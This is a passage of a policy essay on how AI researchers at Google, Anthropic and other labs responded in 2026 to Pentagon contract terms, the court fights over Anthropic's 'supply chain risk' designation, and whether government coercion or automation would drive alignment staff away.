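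Turner raised his objections before he resigned, or in Hirschman's terms, he tried voice before exit. Google security director René Mayrhofer gave a different reason for resigning over the same agreement. In his resignation letter, quoted by People Matters, he calls himself a pacifist and says he decided long ago not to contribute to offensive military work. Stronger limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons might have kept Turner at Google, but probably not Mayrhofer.

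The publicised resignations over military terms came from staff at companies that accepted those terms. Anthropic refused them, so its staff had less reason to leave. The refusal may have strengthened their attachment to the company, although its rising share price also gave them a reason to stay.

A thousand signatures is a small share of Google's workforce, since its parent company employs about 190,000 people. More than nine in ten OpenAI employees signed a staff letter in 2023, but they were defending their chief executive and a share sale, whereas Google's staff were opposing their own managers. Many at Google had not heard of the contract or their colleagues' letter, according to the anonymous DeepMind researcher.

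### The courts and the latest stage

The department had banned Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on 26 March. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the other designation but agreed to decide the case quickly.

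In August Lin struck down the designation before her. She found that the department had punished Anthropic for its speech because it wanted "to make a public example" of the company. Officials had kept negotiating after they announced the ban and had told Anthropic that the two sides were very close to agreement, which seems inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant. The law covers anyone who might "manipulate" the design or operation of a product, and the majority held that Anthropic had done so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks.

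Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is ordinary safety work. The ruling lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier for such work, whatever the reason for it, but does not let the government order a private company to retrain its model. The director of a state lab could give the staff that order.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to any government contractor. On 18 November, the administration urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

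On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. The ban doesn't cover the rest of the federal government. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business. The company still completed a record share sale, which shows that a rich private lab can refuse the government and survive.

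### Would alignment staff leave first?

Hallard based a thought experiment about coercion on the dispute. In his scenario, the government forces Anthropic to supply an existing model on the government's terms. The government then asks for the newest model, and the company agrees, but that model refuses some military tasks because of how the company trained it. After a legal fight, the government makes the company retrain the model to remove the refusals.

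Staff obey, but they work fewer late nights and write more memos to protect themselves. The retraining takes twice as long as usual. Then three or four essential people leave within a month. Hallard expects senior alignment researchers to leave first, because they have strong convictions, can afford to give up their shares, and do the work the order affects most.

In Hallard's scenario, these departures force the lab to reorganise, which slows other teams. Investors lose confidence, the shares fall, and staff who came for the money leave too. The government ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier. Hallard invented the details and offers no data, but his mechanism is consistent with Bolton and colleagues' finding that senior managers were more likely than other officials to leave under a new president.

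The events of 2026 test only part of this argument. Turner fits the prediction well, since he worked on alignment and objected to Google's promise to change safety filters at the government's request. Kalinowski and Mayrhofer do not, because neither was an alignment researcher. There were two publicised resignations at Google, compared with about 1,000 signatures. Others may have left quietly or be waiting for shares to vest.

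Google also chose to sign, and no government has yet forced a frontier lab to retrain a model. Coercion might provoke more departures than a contract did, especially if staff had to remove safeguards they had built. But most of those who protested in 2026 kept their jobs, so a takeover that left daily work unchanged might cause few resignations at first.

### Automation and the power to walk out

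Hallard acknowledges that his argument assumes labs depend on researchers they can't replace, while every frontier lab is trying to automate its research. He contrasts a lab that needs 200 such people with one where 15 executives oversee automated work. Governments know how to put pressure on executives, through board seats, dismissals and personal liability. A government could therefore wait until automation had left the staff without the power to stop it.

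Some evidence from 2026 supports him. In June Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff cuts due to automation had made it harder to resist the Pentagon contract. In 2018, by contrast, threats of resignation and a petition signed by thousands had helped persuade Google to give up Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon.

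But automation is only one of several explanations for the difference. A former employee who resigned over Maven also blamed layoffs and the closure of internal mailing lists and Google's internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms. Staff might have lost this dispute even if AI had written no code.

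Frontier labs also still need people. Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and November 2026, while Claude took over most of its coding. This growth suggests that the lab run by 15 executives is still some way off, but it doesn't prove that researchers have kept their bargaining power, because many of the new employees probably work in sales or support.

Safety staff may keep their power longer than programmers do. If ten of a lab's 50 safety researchers resign and AI systems can do all of their work, the lab loses almost nothing. But if a person still has to check every automated result, and the other 40 have no time to spare, the lab can check 20 percent fewer results. A government determined to move fast could avoid this slowdown by skipping the checks. Hallard leaves open whether AI can replace the judgement of core researchers and alignment teams.

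### Would they work for a state they trusted?

Few of the people who protested in 2026 said they would never work for a government. The open letter's signatories objected to two uses of their models. Anthropic's staff had stayed while it supplied Claude to classified networks, and researchers have left private labs to join Britain's AI Security Institute. A civilian state lab that ruled out both uses and let its safety team delay a release might recruit some of the signatories.

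Public ownership could make limits on a lab's work more secure. Google pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, then removed the pledge from its website in February 2025. A company can drop such a pledge whenever it likes, but a government would have to persuade the legislature to change a limit set by statute. This could be a strong reason for a researcher who left a private lab over a broken promise to join a state lab.

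A safety researcher at a state lab would still have to trust the people running it. The US officials who might set one up demanded that every supplier allow "all lawful uses", and they reportedly removed Burns over his time at Anthropic. Unless Congress wrote stricter limits into law, a state lab under them would probably accept the uses that Anthropic refused. Safety researchers would know this before they applied, and those who objected could go to Anthropic instead, as long as private labs were still allowed.
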